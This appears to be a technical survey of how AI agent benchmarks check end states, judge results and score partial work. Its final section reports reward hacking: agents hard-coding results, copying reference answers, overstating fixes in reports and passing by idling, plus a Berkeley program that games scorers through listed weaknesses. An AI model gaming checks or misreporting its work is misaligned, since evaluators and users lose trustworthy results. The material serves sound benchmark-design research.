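An agent could submit a perfect claim but delete last year's receipts in the process, and none of the ten checks would detect the deletion. AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark of simulated everyday apps, scores agents with tests that check for both the changes the task requires and changes the task gave no reason to make.

A goal check can miss such damage systematically, because it reads only the fields that the goal mentions. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports 20 cases of damage by three models on one task. In 18 of them, the agents left the record's status field unchanged but altered other text, such as the description or the closing notes. The benchmark's checker scored all 18 as successes.

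To catch this, the builder compares the state before and after the run and subtracts the permitted changes. SABench, the benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), writes the rule as a difference between sets:

collateral damage = changes the agent made − (changes the user authorised + routine bookkeeping)

Across 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, 11 models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. The 12.8% figure overstates how often agents make unauthorised changes while completing the work, because 45 of the tasks are deliberately ambiguous. In those tasks the agent should ask a question before changing anything, so the goal has no conditions and automatically counts as met. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of the runs that met the goal included an unauthorised change. Over all 201 tasks, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek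 V3.2 met the goal at similar rates (88.1% and 87.6% of runs), but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%.

The builder has to decide what the agent may do, which is often harder than writing the comparison with the expected end result. If the expense-claim task permits messages only to the manager, an approval request sent to the wrong person counts as damage even if the agent later finds the right one. To allow recovery, the builder should permit messages about the claim to anyone inside the company. The tests for Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business workflows in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), reject duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects.

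The comparison can also be faulty. Before the experiment in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), the researchers deliberately damaged each type of database and confirmed that their program detected the damage.

### Restoring the starting state

If a claim from one run is still in the accounting system when the next run starts, the second agent may find its work already done, or may create a duplicate and fail. Kerboua and colleagues note that the original WebArena kept such changes from one task to the next, and they restart every application from its stored baseline before each task. Hua and Lian recorded a digital fingerprint of every file and checked each rebuilt workspace against those fingerprints.

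The scoring program can also change the state it checks. To calculate the expected result, τ-bench's scorer resets the database, runs the reference solution and leaves the resulting changes in place. The benchmark's own runner still checks the right database state because it records the agent's final state beforehand. Chen's separate program scored the runs after the session had ended, so it checked the state left by the reference solution instead of the agent's. After Chen replayed the recorded tool calls on a clean database, the success rate over 4,320 runs fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Individual agents' rates fell by 24 to 34 percentage points, and a different agent ranked first.

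### When a program can check and when a model must judge

A program can check a result if the environment stores it in a predictable form and the builder can define which values are correct. All ten results of the expense claim meet both conditions. If the employee also wanted a note explaining why the hotel cost more than the policy allows, a program could confirm that the note exists, but a person or a language model would have to judge whether the explanation makes sense.

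In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods at Scale AI, a company that produces training data and evaluations. A program gives the same output the same score every time, but fails a valid solution that its author didn't foresee. A model can assess layout and reasoning, but its scores vary. The company's own judge model gave three identical copies of one file 0, 0.125 and 0.175. A model's score can also be wrong because part of the work never reached it. One judge model gave a perfect financial memo 0.5 when the software that prepared the file had dropped the charts, and 0.98 when the charts were included.

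WebArena-Pro combines programs and model judges. If a criterion has one exact expected result, only a program checks it. For other criteria, programs run first where possible, and a model judge reviews what they reject. The judge can accept correct solutions that nobody expected, but it doesn't review bad work that a program has accepted.

To validate a judge, the builder has people grade a sample of the same outputs, preferably without seeing the judge's verdicts, and compares the results. Kerboua and colleagues did this with 300 runs by six models. Their judge, the small open model Qwen 3.6 27B, agreed with people on 89.5% of criteria, and two more expensive models did barely better. Agreement ranged from 83.1% to 96.9% depending on which model produced the run, so judging errors could distort a comparison between agents.

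Hua and Lian's experts agreed with their judge on 93.8% of 240 gradings. Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is. If 90% of the work is good, a judge that passes everything will agree with people 90% of the time. Hua and Lian therefore also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, a measure that corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Counting wrong passes and wrong failures separately is also useful, because a judge that is mostly too lenient needs a different correction from one that is too strict.

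### How often benchmarks fail good work

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 published runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models from different companies each reviewed every run, including the screenshots, and gave it one of four labels: the agent really failed, the checker rejected valid work, the task was broken, or the evidence was unclear. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels. These included all 74 on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause of the failure. For those runs, the label the people agreed on became final, and a majority vote decided the label where they differed.

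| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Valid work rejected | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 16 (10.7%) | 7 (4.7%) | 5 (3.3%) |

Overall, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong, with a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. WebArena's check had marked a correct list of book recommendations as wrong. One OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. On AssistantBench, which uses the live web, agents ran into broken search engines and pages that required proof of being human. WorkArena, whose checks read specific database fields, had no wrong verdicts out of 24, which is still compatible with a true error rate of around 10%.

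Such labels involve judgement. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, the share of verdicts labelled wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% across the four sets of labels. The study also covers only failures, so it can't show how many passes were undeserved or what the corrected pass rates would be.

Broken tasks matter more as agents improve. If 5 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are impossible, they account for 8% of the failures of an agent that fails 60 tasks, but half the failures of an agent that fails 10.

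### Rejected solutions, ambiguous rules and impossible tasks

Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks for agents that work through a command line, went through human review, automated review and tests for cheating before its release. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, still found 28 tasks that needed repair, some for more than one reason. In 57% of these, the instructions and the checks disagreed. For example, one task asked for a faster database query, but its check also required the database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instructions never mentioned. In 43%, something outside the task had changed since release, such as a software package or a website. In 29%, the limits on memory, time or other resources were too tight.

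The repairs changed agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points and their ranks by up to three places, though the overall order of the 19 agents changed little. Pass rates on five tasks rose from 15% or less to more than 50%, mostly because the repaired checks accepted valid solutions. Other repairs made tasks stricter, and the two weakest agents scored lower on the new version.

Ambiguous rules can also cause a benchmark to wrongly fail an agent that broke no rule as written. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examines the airline tasks in τ²-bench. The airline's policy forbids changing flights on the cheapest type of ticket, but it allows those passengers to upgrade and allows passengers in higher classes to change flights. It doesn't specify whether someone may upgrade first and then change. Some agents tried this and others refused. Cao considers both choices defensible,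 but the benchmark accepted only one.

Cao found gaps of this sort in 7 of the 50 airline tasks. Three models passed 37% of runs on those tasks and 51% on the rest. GPT-5, the strongest of the three, had the largest drop, passing 32.1% of runs on the affected tasks and 64.5% on the others, which suggests that the affected tasks were not merely harder. The shop tasks also had ambiguous rules, but the tools blocked the disputed actions, so the ambiguity didn't lower scores. τ³-bench revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven. According to Cao, it edited individual tasks but not the policy, so two tasks that depend on the same ambiguity now have opposite answers.

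Time limits can also make a task impossible for some agents but not others. More than half of the failed runs on the repaired Terminal-Bench timed out. Under the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in one agent program than in another, and most of that gap disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long. A builder who wants to measure speed can keep a tight limit, but should report it with the score.

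### Testing the task before release

The first test of a task is to run a reference solution, which must pass under the same limits as the agent. This exposes missing files, broken tools and checks that no solution can satisfy. Barres and colleagues also confirm that a task remains unsolved until every solution step is complete. When a limit proves too tight, Buchanan and colleagues set it to at least about 1.5 times what the reference solution and its checks need. They rerun the solution when someone proposes a change, which also detects outside changes that have broken the task since release.

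A reference solution can pass a check that rejects every other valid answer, because the same person often wrote both. The builder therefore needs to test the check on several correct solutions that differ in ways the instructions allow. For the expense claim, one solution might save the receipts as images, another might save them as PDF files, and another might put the claim number in the subject line of the message to the employee. Agents' failed runs can provide more test cases, since some may contain valid solutions that the builder didn't think of.

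The remaining test is to have people solve the task from the instructions alone, with the same files, tools and policy as the agent and without seeing the checks. If they can't finish, something is missing. If two careful people leave different end states, the builder must either clarify the rule or accept both results. For example, if the expenses policy didn't say which day's exchange rate to use, one person might use the day of payment and another the day of the claim, and the check would fail one of them even though both had followed the policy.

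Published benchmarks come close to this but don't fully do it. In WebArena-Pro, a second annotator confirms on the live application that the task is feasible, but the same annotator also finalises the grading criteria. Hua and Lian had two outside reviewers judge whether the files an employee could see contained enough evidence for each of 72 criteria. The reviewers agreed on 66, and the review revealed one real gap, which the researchers filled before the runs.

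These tests help keep checks from rejecting good work, but they show little about whether the checks reject bad work. Shi and colleagues generated 603 checking programs that all gave the reference answers full marks. When they then corrupted the most important number in the finished work for 38 tasks, the programs failed none of the corrupted work.

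## Choosing how unfinished work is scored

Once the checks work, every run produces a list of results, such as eight checks met and two failed. The builder then needs a rule for turning that list into a score. Nearly all rules in use give 1 to a run that meets every check, but an unfinished run can score anything from 0 to 1 depending on the rule.

### Counting the checks

The two simplest rules are all-or-nothing, which produces the pass rate, and the plain fraction of checks met, *k* ÷ *m*. In a weighted fraction, the builder gives each check a weight *w*, with all the weights adding up to 1, and the run earns some share *c* of each weight:

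weighted fraction = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*c*ₘ

The share *c* is usually 0 or 1, but it can lie in between when a result can be nearly right. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional computer work by Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), has a task in which the agent programs a cutting machine. A simulator cuts the part, and a script compares its surface with a reference:

score = 0.70 × share of the surface within 0.3 mm + 0.30 × share within 2.0 mm

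A point within 0.3 mm of the reference is also within 2.0 mm, so it earns full credit. A point 1 mm away earns 0.30.

TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of 175 tasks in a simulated software company, adds a bonus for finishing. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *The Agent Company*, gave each checkpoint a number of points according to its importance, and someone who hadn't written the tasks reviewed the points for consistency. They wanted to reward progress while "strongly incentivizing full task completion", so they defined the score as:

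score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × (1 if every checkpoint passes, otherwise 0)

An unfinished run therefore always scores below 0.5. On a task with ten equal checkpoints, passing the last one raises the score from 0.45 to 1. The bonus doesn't change how unfinished runs on a task rank against each other. It only widens the gap between them and a finished run.

Averaged over all tasks, this score is halfway between the average share of points earned and the pass rate. The best agent in the paper's results, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3%, so it earned about 48.3% of the points on average. A reader needs the pass rate to work this out, because a score of 40% could come from an agent that earns 80% of the points on every task and finishes none, or from one that finishes 40% of the tasks and earns nothing on the rest.

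Inspect Evals' *The Agent Company*, an adaptation of the benchmark for a public library of AI evaluations, reports separately whether a run passed and what share of the checkpoints it met. Its documentation lists results next to those of an earlier published run by a different model. On one spreadsheet task, the earlier run scored 0.25 and the new one 0.50. The earlier scores seem to follow the original formula, which halves the credit for unfinished tasks, since no unfinished task in that run scored above 0.44. If so, both agents earned about half of the available credit on the spreadsheet task, and their scores differ because of the scoring rule.

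### When one failed check affects the others

Under the rules described so far, an agent that fails a check loses only that check's credit and any bonus for finishing. WebArena-Pro, the benchmark of 20 web applications, also lets a builder declare that one check depends on another. The checks form a graph without loops, and if one fails, every check that depends on it also counts as failed. The partial score is the share of checks that still count as met. A pass requires every check, so the graph can lower a partial score but never changes the pass rate.

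A benchmark's builder decides which checks depend on others. In one WebArena-Pro task, an agent had to email a question to a contact called Leon Green and sent it to the wrong address. Kerboua and colleagues report that the check on the recipient failed but the check on the message's content passed. If the content check had depended on the recipient check, the agent would have earned no credit for the email.

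Caps and gates deal with requirements that no amount of other good work can replace. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, use both in a benchmark of 100 programming tasks, where the grading is meant to reflect whether the person who maintains the software would accept the change. A failed gate sets the whole score to zero. A failed "blocker" limits the score to a cap that the task's author chooses, for example 0.60:

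- If any gate fails, score = 0.
- If a blocker fails but no gate does, score = the weighted fraction or the cap, whichever is lower.
- Otherwise, score = the weighted fraction.

Vrdoljak and colleagues introduced the caps because a change that lacks an essential property could otherwise score well by meeting the other criteria. They use gates only for conditions that a maintainer would insist on regardless of the change's other merits, such as leaving the project's own tests untouched.

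Blockers lowered the scores of 274 of the 3,495 runs by seven models, and gates set 80 scores to zero. Without these rules, Claude Opus 5.5 would have gained 3.7 points and GPT-6 Astra 2.9, but the ranking would have stayed the same. The effect on a single task can be much larger. On one task about cancelling queued jobs, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 scored zero on every run, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%.

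Gates are also the most common pattern in Agents' Last Exam. In the cutting-machine task, a collision between the cutter and the part sets the score to zero, however close the finished shape is to the reference. Sun and colleagues say that an agent could otherwise earn credit for work that only looks right.

A gate can also give useful work a zero because of a minor omission. One of their tasks asks the agent to turn an orchestral recording into a printed score, a MIDI file (which stores the notes for playback) and a screenshot of the notation program. Claude Opus 4.7 exported the MIDI file, but the reviewers couldn't confirm that it had delivered the other two, so it scored zero before the scoring program compared any notes. The missing printed score is a serious fault, since an orchestra plays from it. But a missing screenshot alone would also have produced a zero, even though an orchestra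 doesn't need it.

### Passing with some checks failed

A benchmark can let a run pass even if it fails some checks. In *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday digital work, a run passes if its weighted score is at least 85% and no component of the grading rubric scores below 3. The minimum for each component prevents good marks elsewhere from offsetting one very poor part. The grader takes the results of the benchmark's direct tests into account, but they can't fail a run by themselves, because an isolated fault, such as a cited page that won't load, may matter little to the whole result.

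Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues (2026), in *sudo L7*, instead choose which criteria a run must meet. Their benchmark has 60 programming tasks that resemble the loosely worded requests senior engineers receive. Task authors sort the criteria by severity:

- **Crux** criteria are the point of the task.
- **Critical** criteria sink the work if the agent misses them.
- **Major** criteria may sink it.
- **Minor** criteria are worth meeting but rarely decisive.

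A run passes if it meets all the crux and critical criteria, which together make up 374 of the 1,287. A criterion the agent only partly meets counts as missed.

This rule ignores small faults but is strict about anything the task author considers essential, including whether the agent reports its work honestly. More than half of the 374 criteria concern something other than whether the code works. In one task, the agent had to make the fraud labels in a dataset trustworthy. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more than Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, but it failed because its report opened by claiming that it had fixed the labelling when known problems remained. Heiner and colleagues defend this strictness by comparing the agent's report to a coworker's, where one overstated claim makes a reviewer doubt the rest.

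The weak point is how the criteria are sorted by severity. Almost half are "major", which by definition means that missing one may ruin the work, yet an agent can miss several and still pass. Heiner and colleagues do make it easy to test other choices. The grader isn't given the severities, and the software applies them only after grading, so anyone with the stored results can rescore the same runs under a different rule.

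### One expense claim under six rules

Suppose in a second run of the expense claim task, the agent enters the wrong return date. The manager approves the claim without noticing the error. The agent then saves the claim but doesn't submit it, and sends the employee the claim number. Check 3 (the travel dates) and check 9 (the "submitted" status) fail, and the other eight pass. In the earlier run, where the agent asked the wrong colleague for approval, checks 8, 9 and 10 failed.

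The table scores both runs under six rules. For the cap, it assumes that the builder has marked submission as essential.

| Rule | Calculation for the new run | New run | Earlier run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 10 of 10 checks needed | 0 | 0 |
| Each check depends on the one before | only checks 1 and 2 still count | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Half the fraction plus a half-point bonus | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
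| Cap of 0.60 for a failed essential | the lower of 0.8 and 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Plain fraction | 8 ÷ 10 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Pass at 75% | 0.8 is above the threshold | 1 | 0 |

The new run scores anywhere from 0 to 1 depending on the rule, and the choice of rule also changes which run ranks higher. The new run scores higher on the plain fraction, much lower when each check depends on the one before, and the same under the cap. To the employee, the two runs look much the same, since neither leads to a payment.

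The result also depends on choices within each rule. A strict chain of ten checks is unrealistic here, because the account codes can be right even if the travel dates are wrong. If the builder declares only that the message to the employee depends on submission, check 10 fails along with checks 3 and 9, and the new run scores 0.7 instead of the 0.2 it would get under a strict chain. The run would fail with a pass threshold of 85%. Under a rule like the one in sudo L7, it would fail if submission were critical, but pass if the only critical checks were the amounts and the manager's approval.

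### How weights and splitting change the score

A plain fraction of checks passed depends on how many checks the builder happens to write for each part of the task. Suppose a version of the expense claim has one check on the total amount and ten easy ones for things like file names and date formats. An agent that gets the amount wrong but passes the ten easy checks scores 10 ÷ 11, or 0.91, while one that gets only the amount right scores 0.09.

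Weights can correct this for only one essential result. To stop the easy checks from outweighing the amount, the builder must give the amount more than half of the total weight, and only one check can have that much. If the amount and the manager's approval each have a weight of 0.4, a claim for the wrong amount can still score 0.6. Caps and gates don't have this limit, because a builder can attach one to every essential check.

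Splitting a check into smaller ones also changes a partial-credit score. In the expense claim, checks 4, 6 and 7 cover the amounts, account codes and receipt links, each for all four lines. If the builder writes a separate check for each line, the ten checks become 19. The run with the wrong date and no submission then meets 17 of them, so its score rises from 0.80 to 0.89 and clears an 85% threshold, even though the agent did the same work. An all-or-nothing score doesn't change, because a run meets all four smaller checks only if it would have met the original one.

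The KNOWS benchmark shows how much such choices matter on real tasks. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) presents the benchmark's 110 tasks, in which an agent researches a subject on the web and turns the findings into a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Each task has about six checkpoints, each a group of checks. In one task, the agent makes a school presentation on the history of video games. This task has six checks on the title slide, eight on the content slides, four on the summary slide and four on the images.

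The table below applies the benchmark's four metrics to an invented result for this task. The agent passes every check on the title and summary slides but only half of those on the content slides and the images. The last column gives the actual average over all tasks for the best agent, Perplexity's Comet browser running Claude Opus 4.7.

| Metric | Calculation for one task | Invented result | Comet's average |
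|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1 if every check passes, otherwise 0 | 0 | 2.7% |
| Average successful checkpoints | share of checkpoints with every check met | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50 | 35.4% |
| Average checkpoint fraction | share of checks met in each checkpoint, averaged over checkpoints | (1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.75 | 70.0% |
| Step fraction | share of all checks met | 16 ÷ 22 = 0.73 | 64.7% |

Comet scores 70.0% when partly complete checkpoints earn partial credit, 35.4% when only complete checkpoints earn credit, and 2.7% when only complete tasks do. The success rate cannot exceed the share of complete checkpoints, which cannot exceed the average checkpoint fraction.

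The step fraction can fall above or below either checkpoint metric in this order. Gill and colleagues describe it as the loosest of the four, but Comet scored lower on it than on the average checkpoint fraction. Both metrics give credit for every check met, but the average checkpoint fraction weights all checkpoints equally, while the step fraction gives more weight to those with more checks, where Comet evidently did worse. The weighting accounts for the whole gap, which was 5.3 points overall and 7.8 points on slide tasks.

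One set of slides by Comet met 59% of its checks and had an average checkpoint fraction of 54%, but Gill and colleagues considered it unusable because of its layout. Only 14% of its checkpoints were complete. Counting only complete checkpoints therefore gave a score closer to the slides' actual value, probably because correct text is of little use on a slide if it is in the wrong place.

### The case for partial credit

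The main argument for partial credit is that a pass rate throws away information when passes are rare. Four of the seven models in ExpertCrowd-SWE almost never earned full credit:

| Model | Runs with full credit | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.8% | 40.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 1.0% | 33.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.0% | 32.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.0% | 32.2% |

Vrdoljak and colleagues chose partial credit because a pass rate would put all four models within a range of less than three points. With partial credit, Gemini leads Qwen by 6.5 points, with a 95% interval from 3.0 to 11.0. The three models other than Gemini are still too close to separate, so most of the wider spread comes from Gemini's lead.

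Failed runs can also differ greatly in how much they achieve. On WebArena-Pro, five coding agents failed 633 of their 1,500 runs, and 59.2% of those failures earned some credit. One agent prepared a complete sales order but reached the 50-step limit before saving it. Another stopped after reporting that the page it had to publish didn't exist.

Partial credit also reduces the effect of faulty checks, whose errors compound under an all-or-nothing rule. If each of the roughly 25 checks in a typical KNOWS task wrongly rejected good work just 2% of the time, independently of the others, a perfect result would pass every check only about 60% of the time but would still earn 98% of the credit on average. The actual error rate may be higher, since the evaluators agreed with a human expert on only 82 of 100 sampled checks. But in some of those disagreements the evaluators may have accepted bad work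 rather than rejected good work, and the finished examples the researchers made for each task passed every check.

TheAgentCompany had similar problems. Inspect Evals found that some of the benchmark's original scoring programs rejected correct answers over small differences in formatting, and that others required results that the instructions hadn't mentioned. Partial credit reduces the effect of such errors, but fixing the checks is better, because a faulty check also distorts a partial score.

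### The case for a strict pass

Suppose an agent meets nine of the ten checks on the expense claim but types 241.50 where the receipt shows 214.50. Its score as a plain fraction is 0.9. If the accounts department notices the mistake, it returns the claim and the employee has to correct it, get it approved again and resubmit it. If nobody notices, the company is worse off than if there had been no claim, because it pays the wrong amount and someone may later have to find the error, explain it and recover the money.

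A fraction can't show this, because the worst possible score is zero. *SQBench* (2026), a benchmark of 220 business tasks, goes part of the way by subtracting a penalty for risky or harmful actions:

performance = completion − risk penalty, or 0 if the result would be negative

A run passes only if its completion is 1 and its penalty is 0, so an agent that does all the work but also causes harm fails. The performance score can't go below zero, so an agent that does a little good and a lot of harm scores the same as one that does nothing. A builder who wants to tell them apart has to allow negative scores or report harm separately. *SQBench* ranks agents by strict passes and uses the performance score only for diagnosis.

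Strictness also matters when someone is choosing between agents, because average partial credit can favour an agent that fails less badly over one that finishes more often. On WebArena-Pro, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 62.3% of the tasks and Kimi 3.1 Pro passed 60.7%, but their partial scores were 73.5% and 73.8%. Kimi's failed runs earned 33% of the available credit on average, compared with 30% for Opus. Three other models swapped places completely:

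| Model | Success rate | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 25.3% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 23.7% | 35.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 22.3% | 36.6% |

These gaps are small enough to be chance, but Agents' Last Exam shows the same pattern. GPT-5.5 passed 38.1% of its easiest tasks with OpenAI's Codex program and 32.8% with a simpler program that the researchers built, but its mean score was lower with Codex, at 64.7% compared with 67.4%. Someone who needs finished work would choose the agent with more passes in each case, while someone with staff to complete the unfinished work could reasonably choose the one with the higher mean score.

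The usual objection to a strict pass, that it treats a trivial fault like a serious one, is a good reason to remove trivial checks from the pass requirement, as sudo L7 does. It doesn't justify giving credit for a result that nobody can use. With partial credit, a high fraction may mean only that the hard part remains, because agents often complete the easy parts of a task. In the case of the unsaved sales order, the agent had gathered all the information and filled in the form, but the company still had no order.

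### What an unfinished result is worth to its user

The builder can choose between these rules by asking what happens to an unfinished result. One way to put a number on its value is to compare the work that remains with doing the whole job by hand:

worth = 1 − (time a person must still spend ÷ time the whole job takes by hand)

Suppose the expense claim takes 30 minutes by hand. If a colleague needs ten minutes to review the agent's draft and five to correct the date and submit it, the draft is worth 1 − 15 ÷ 30, or 0.5. If nobody checks a claim with the wrong amount and the mistake later takes an hour to fix, the claim is worth 1 − 60 ÷ 30, or −1. Because checking takes time, even a flawless claim is worth less than 1 if someone reviews it. The formula leaves out harm other than lost time, such as a lost customer or a leaked file.

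A builder will rarely measure these times for every possible failure, but a rough answer is enough to choose a rule:

| What the user can do with an unfinished result | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because only the complete result is of use | All-or-nothing |
| Use it despite small faults, but not without certain essentials | A pass that requires every essential check |
| Use each finished part separately, as with 100 translated letters | A fraction, with weights for the value of each part |
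| Use later parts only if earlier ones are right | A fraction with prerequisites |
| Have a person finish it | A fraction, with weights for the time each part saves and a cap if an essential is missing |
| Suffer harm from it | A gate, or a score that can go below zero |

A threshold such as 75% or 85% suits a user who can tolerate any combination of faults that still meets it. Few users can, unless the checks are about equally important, so a threshold usually needs a separate requirement that the essential checks pass. A benchmark for several kinds of user should report the pass rate and the fraction of checks passed as separate numbers, and keep the result of every check so that each user can apply the rule that fits.

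## Testing whether the score can be earned without the work

Under any scoring rule, a score is useful only if an agent has to do the work to earn it. Weak checks can pass an agent that did nothing, looked up the answer or interfered with the scoring. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent meets a task's checks but defeats the task's purpose. People often prefer the pass rate because finishing a whole task seems harder to fake than producing one good turn, but because of weak checks, this is true of some benchmarks and badly wrong for others.

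### Why finishing looks harder to fake

An agent that guesses at random on a four-option question is right 25% of the time. If a task has ten independent conditions and a guess meets each one half the time, the chance of meeting all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. With partial credit, the same agent scores 0.5 on average because it meets five of the ten conditions on average.

The calculation assumes that the agent gets one attempt, that the conditions are independent, and that the starting state does not already meet them. If the agent can submit many times and learns only whether the whole task passed, it needs about 512 attempts on average to find the right combination. If the benchmark also shows which conditions failed, two attempts are enough, because the agent only has to switch the answers that were wrong.

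Checking the end state adds protection because a plausible report doesn't change the database. In the expense claim, the agent reported that it had submitted the claim, but the accounting system still showed a draft. This protection is lost when the result is itself text that a language model judges, and it is weak if the agent can write directly to the records that the check reads.

Later steps often need real results from earlier ones. The accounting system issues a claim number only when someone creates a claim, so an agent that skipped that step has no valid number to send to the employee. But a shortcut can let an agent finish without those results. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks, both separately and in chains, with natural shortcuts such as skipping a verification step or inferring the answer from information stored near the task. The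 lowest rate of exploiting these shortcuts was 0%, so the risk that an agent will fake completion depends on the agent as well as the task.

A strict pass also gives no credit for easy fragments, which removes the reason to collect them.

### Farming partial credit

In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an agent they had trained on a boat-racing game, CoastRunners. The aim is to finish the race quickly, but players score points by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

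The boat collected credit for the same result many times. Most of the benchmarks described so far prevent this by scoring the end state, so an agent that links the same receipt ten times gets credit for it once. The problem returns if a builder awards points during the run, such as for each useful action. It matters most when a developer trains an agent on the score, because training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score.

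Ng, Harada and Russell had worked out in 1999 when credit for progress is harmless. One of their examples was a simulated cyclist that earned credit for riding towards its goal and lost none for riding away, and so learned to ride in circles. Their solution gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which can measure how close the state is to the goal. The extra credit for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ is then:

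*F*(*s*, *s*′) = *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

The discount factor *γ* is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With *γ* = 1, the agent gains credit when the potential rises and loses the same amount when it falls. Over a whole run from state *s*₀ to state *s*ₜ, the intermediate terms cancel:

total extra credit = Φ(*s*ₜ) − Φ(*s*₀)

An agent that returns to an earlier state has therefore gained no extra credit overall. If every run also ends with the same potential, such as zero, the total extra credit is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't change which way of acting is best. This is the theorem on potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any bonus without this form changes the best way of acting in some task.

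Ordinary partial credit doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because the agent keeps its credit for unfinished work when the run ends. Suppose an agent can choose between a cautious plan that always passes seven of ten checks but never finishes the task, and a riskier plan that finishes the task 60% of the time and otherwise passes none. The cautious plan averages 0.7 in partial credit with a pass rate of 0%, while the riskier plan averages 0.6 with a pass rate of 60%. An agent that learns to maximise partial credit will choose the cautious plan, even if only a finished task is useful.

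An agent can even earn partial credit by doing nothing. If the expense claim task had two more checks, one that other people's claims are unchanged and one that no mail is missing, an idle agent would pass both and score 2 out of 12. Such checks work better as gates, which can only take credit away.

### Passing without doing the task

Strict scoring doesn't help if an agent can pass the checks without doing the work. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, with an agent that returned only empty responses. This agent passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks.

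The idle agent passed because some customers ask for things that the airline's policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A good agent refuses, which leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also passes, even though the scorer compares every field. A reader can't correct for this by subtracting 38 points from other agents' scores, because an agent that attempts these tasks may wrongly change the ticket and fail. The builder could report the refusal tasks separately, or require the agent to refuse and give the customer the right reason.

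Zhu and colleagues then audited ten widely used agent benchmarks for two properties. A benchmark has *task validity* if an agent can solve a task only by having the ability it is meant to measure. It has *outcome validity* if a positive result shows that the agent solved the task. Seven benchmarks had flaws in task validity, and seven had flaws in outcome validity. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of them. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overstated the rate of correct code by 31 percentage points because its tests covered too few kinds of input. WebArena overstated performance by 5.2%, partly because it matched text loosely.

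Incomplete tests can also pass an agent that honestly tried and failed. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct patch, which made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. *SWE-ABS* (2026) generated plausible but wrong patches and added tests that reject them. These stronger tests showed that about one in five of the leading agents' previously passing patches were wrong.

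In 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, built a program that searches benchmarks for ways to score without doing the tasks. The program solved no tasks, but Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that it scored 100% on six of eight benchmarks. On the other two, it scored about 98% on GAIA, whose questions require web research, and 73% on OSWorld, roughly what people scored when that benchmark launched.

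A summary on daily.dev lists seven kinds of weakness that the team found repeatedly:

- The agent and the scoring program share an environment.
- The benchmark supplies the answers along with the tests.
- The scorer executes input that it should treat only as data.
- A model judge receives the agent's text without any filtering.
- Text matching is too loose.
- The scoring logic contains errors.
- The scorer trusts the output of code that the agent controls.

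Several of these weaknesses let an agent influence the scorer. An agent can use one such weakness to pass every check at once, however many there are. The 1 in 1,024 chance applies only to an agent that guesses the answers, not to one that controls the scorer.

### How often agents cheat

The Berkeley audit used a program designed to exploit benchmarks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary agents, using language models to search the trajectories of 1,634 runs on three benchmarks. In eight cases, an agent had found the benchmark's reference answers online. On AssistantBench, where agents research questions on the web, some agents scored higher by guessing from common patterns than by doing the required search. On two scientific benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

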